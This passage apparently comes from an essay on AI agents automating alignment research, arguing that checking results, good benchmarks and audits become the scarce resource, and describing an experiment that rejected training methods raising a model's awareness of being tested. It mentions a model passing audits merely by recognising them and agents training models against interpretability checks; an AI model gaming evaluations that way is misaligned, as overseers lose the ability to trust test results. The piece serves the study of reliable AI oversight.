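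Checking results can become a much tighter limit on research than computing power. Suppose a group produces 50 results a year and can check 100. Adding a researcher who produces five a year gives people five more results they can rely on. If AI agents raise production to 10,000, adding that researcher gives them no more, but adding someone who can check 20 a year gives them 20 more.

Good benchmarks become more valuable for the same reason. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, their improvements didn't carry over to other tests. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues examined about 25 of its questions and 25 of the model's answers by hand. They also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a set of automated audits, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. In that experiment they rejected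 any method that made the model more aware of being tested, since it could then pass the audits just by recognising them.

Interpretability researchers can help here by measuring test awareness or building audits with known answers. These tools should keep their value even if agents take over most other research, as long as the agents don't train models against them. Work that agents will soon do cheaply is worth less. If a person spends all of 2027 labelling features that an agent could label in a week in 2028, the only benefit is having the labels a year earlier.
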